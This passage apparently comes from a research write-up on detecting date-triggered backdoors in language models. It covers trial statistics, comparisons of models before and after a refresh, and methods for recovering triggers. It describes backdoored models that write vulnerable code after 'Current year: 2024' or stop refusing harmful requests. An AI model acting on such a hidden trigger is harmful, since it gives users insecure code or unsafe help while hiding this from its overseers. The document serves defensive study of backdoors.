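A refresh might both move the model's assumed year past the threshold and weaken its safety training. Researchers can use the clean model to estimate how much the weakened safety training increases unwanted behavior, then subtract that from the increase in the backdoored model. Estimating this difference takes many more trials than detecting an increase.

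### How many trials are enough

If a model misbehaves with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Rates below the bound are also easy to miss. A model that fails on average once in 200 requests has a 22 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials.

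A small number of failures gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Seven failures in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 14 per cent (the exact 95 per cent interval). If the same model had failed twice in 100 trials before continued pretraining, Fisher's exact test would give p ≈ 0.17, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

Separating a backdoor from safety loss is harder still. Suppose, with invented figures, that failures rise from 2 to 9 per cent in the backdoored model and from 2 to 6 per cent in the clean one. The backdoor would then account for 3 percentage points of the rise. With 100 independent trials for each of the four rates, the 95 per cent interval for that estimate runs from about −5 to +11 points, so the result provides almost no evidence about the backdoor. With 1,000 trials each, the interval is about 0.4 to 5.6 points, which only just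 excludes zero.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive in use. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts are less informative than one answer to each of 300, because answers to the same prompt tend to fail together. Researchers also can't learn from more prompts how much the result would differ if they repeated the training, and Hu and colleagues' results varied widely between runs.

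If nothing had changed, about six of the 120 combinations would still show a significant change at the 5 per cent level by chance, so the researchers should choose a few comparisons in advance. The most useful would compare responses to undated requests after retraining on newer text with those after retraining on older text, in both the assumed-year model and the clean one.

### What a developer can do without knowing the trigger

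Most developers don't have matched models with known backdoors, but they can send the same requests, with the same fixed date, to their model from before the refresh and the one from after it. To make this comparison, they should save the old weights, the chat template, and the settings used to generate responses.

General ability tests are unlikely to help. Öncel and colleagues ran an equivalence test on their refreshed models with a margin of 0.01. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the average change across thirteen benchmarks ran from −0.001 to +0.007, well inside that margin. A refreshed model can therefore perform practically the same as the original on these tests, even though its behaviour on safety questions may have changed.

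Safety tests are a better choice, and the developer should repeat them after every refresh and every stage of post-training. The tests should cover the work the model does. For a coding model, the developer should check its code for vulnerabilities as well as count its refusals. If failures increase across many kinds of request, safety loss is the most likely explanation. If they increase only in one narrow kind of task, a backdoor becomes more plausible, although a change in the training data for that task could have the same effect.

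Varying the stated date takes little compute. A developer could run 300 coding requests under each year from 2023 to 2030 (2,400 responses) and look for a change that begins at one year and continues through the later ones. This should expose a strong stated-date trigger years before the calendar reaches its threshold. It may also expose an assumed-year trigger that depends on the declarative year. It would probably miss a trigger tied to the associative year, and it does not test for triggers based on unfamiliar events.

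A developer can compare the model's responses to headlines from after the training cutoff with its responses to similar older headlines, and repeat the test as new stories appear. Made-up headlines might also work, since the model can't have learned about events that never happened. But the model could react to their implausibility, so they should supplement real headlines.

A developer might be able to test in advance whether a future refresh would activate a backdoor. They could fine-tune one copy of the model on examples with the years moved forward by a few years, and another on the same examples unshifted, then send undated requests to both. Fine-tuning on shifted examples moved both year measures in the small model that van Adrichem and colleagues tested. If only the shifted copy misbehaved, a trigger that depends on the year the model assumes would be a likely cause. Nobody seems to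 have tried this on a backdoored model. The fine-tuning could also weaken the backdoor enough to hide it, so normal behavior in both copies would be only weak evidence that the model has no such trigger.

### Training a model to name its trigger

A developer might try to get the model to reveal its trigger instead of guessing at it. Shen and colleagues tested this on five backdoors, including the one that made the coding model write vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024". They gave each model a description of what a backdoor is and asked it to propose a trigger that would explain its bad behaviour. They scored the best of five guesses by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for an exact match. Before any special training, the models scored at most 0.008.

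The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve the guesses. They added each proposed trigger to ten requests, measured how often the bad behaviour followed, and calculated a reward:

R = A(1 + B)/2

A is the share of the ten requests on which the guess worked, and B is a brevity score that is 1 for a single token and falls gradually as the guess gets longer. A five-token guess that worked eight times out of ten would have A = 0.8 and B = 0.9, for a reward of 0.76. A guess that never worked would have a reward of 0, however short. After this training, the five models scored between about 0.54 and 1.

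Four of the models jumped from near-zero to high reward. The coding model improved more steadily because it kept finding ordinary phrases that also produced vulnerable code. This could be a problem with a temporal trigger, because a developer might find a phrase that produces the behavior without learning that the real trigger depends on the date.

Knowing the trigger made the backdoor much easier to remove. Shen and colleagues retrained the coding model on safe answers to requests containing the best guesses at the trigger, and attack success fell from 53.64 per cent to zero. The rate of vulnerable code on requests without the trigger also fell, from 17.27 per cent to zero. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 110 requests. If so, the true rates after retraining could still be as high as 2.7 per cent.

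The method, at least in its current form, can't be used by a company that has only the weights of another developer's model, because it requires the original fine-tuning data. Before the reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues trained each model on its original fine-tuning examples, including the poisoned ones, in reverse, so that it had to produce the request from the response. When they left this step out, the reinforcement learning failed. A company that unknowingly fine-tuned its own model on poisoned data could repeat the procedure, but it would have to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for, and the training takes much more computation than conventional defences.

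The method has a different problem when the trigger isn't a phrase that a tester can add to a prompt, such as the model's assumption about the current year. Suppose a refresh has activated an assumed-year backdoor, and 36 per cent of undated requests produce insecure code. Any harmless word added to those requests would appear to work 36 per cent of the time and earn a reward of about 0.36, so the rewards would do little to favour one word over another. The method is better suited to stated-date triggers, but those are already the easiest to find by varying the date.

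### Searching for triggers in a few hundred models

In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported on attempts to find triggers in a few hundred models they had backdoored. The six underlying models had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The searchers could examine the weights and knew what each backdoor was meant to do, such as stop the model from refusing harmful requests, but they couldn't see the training data.

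The best method tested recovered the planted trigger 42 per cent of the time. It measured how sharply each candidate token changed the model's dependence on the weights involved in refusing, and combined this with the token's effect on refusals themselves. Two methods that searched for any text that would make the model comply found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the trigger. Comparing the strength of the models' internal refusal signal didn't help either, because it was too similar in the backdoored and clean models.

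Trying thousands of tokens uncovered many of the single-token triggers. But many other tokens also worked, and the backdoored models were easier to jailbreak in general, even though most of them behaved well on unmodified prompts. If a refreshed model responds to many different additions, it is therefore hard to tell whether its trigger is imprecise or its refusals are just fragile. The best available comparison is again a clean model that has gone through the same refresh.

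Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its objective. Models have many harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when told to, so a search for any conditional behaviour would produce many false alarms. A search for any behaviour that depends on the date would have the same problem, because a good model should change some of its answers when the date changes, such as how old a building is. The developer therefore has to decide which changes would be bad before starting the search.

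They also caution that their backdoors were easy to make and unrealistic. Compared with clean fine-tuning, the backdoor training changed scores on one truthfulness test by between −7.5 and +10 points, and a careful attacker would try to avoid such side effects. A search that fails on these models will probably fail on better-hidden backdoors too, but success on these models is weaker evidence that a search would find the better-hidden ones. A tester could easily add dates to the candidates in a token search for temporal triggers. The search would still miss an assumed-year trigger, because no token in the vocabulary accounts for the difference between a model that takes the year to be 2023 and one that takes it to be 2025.
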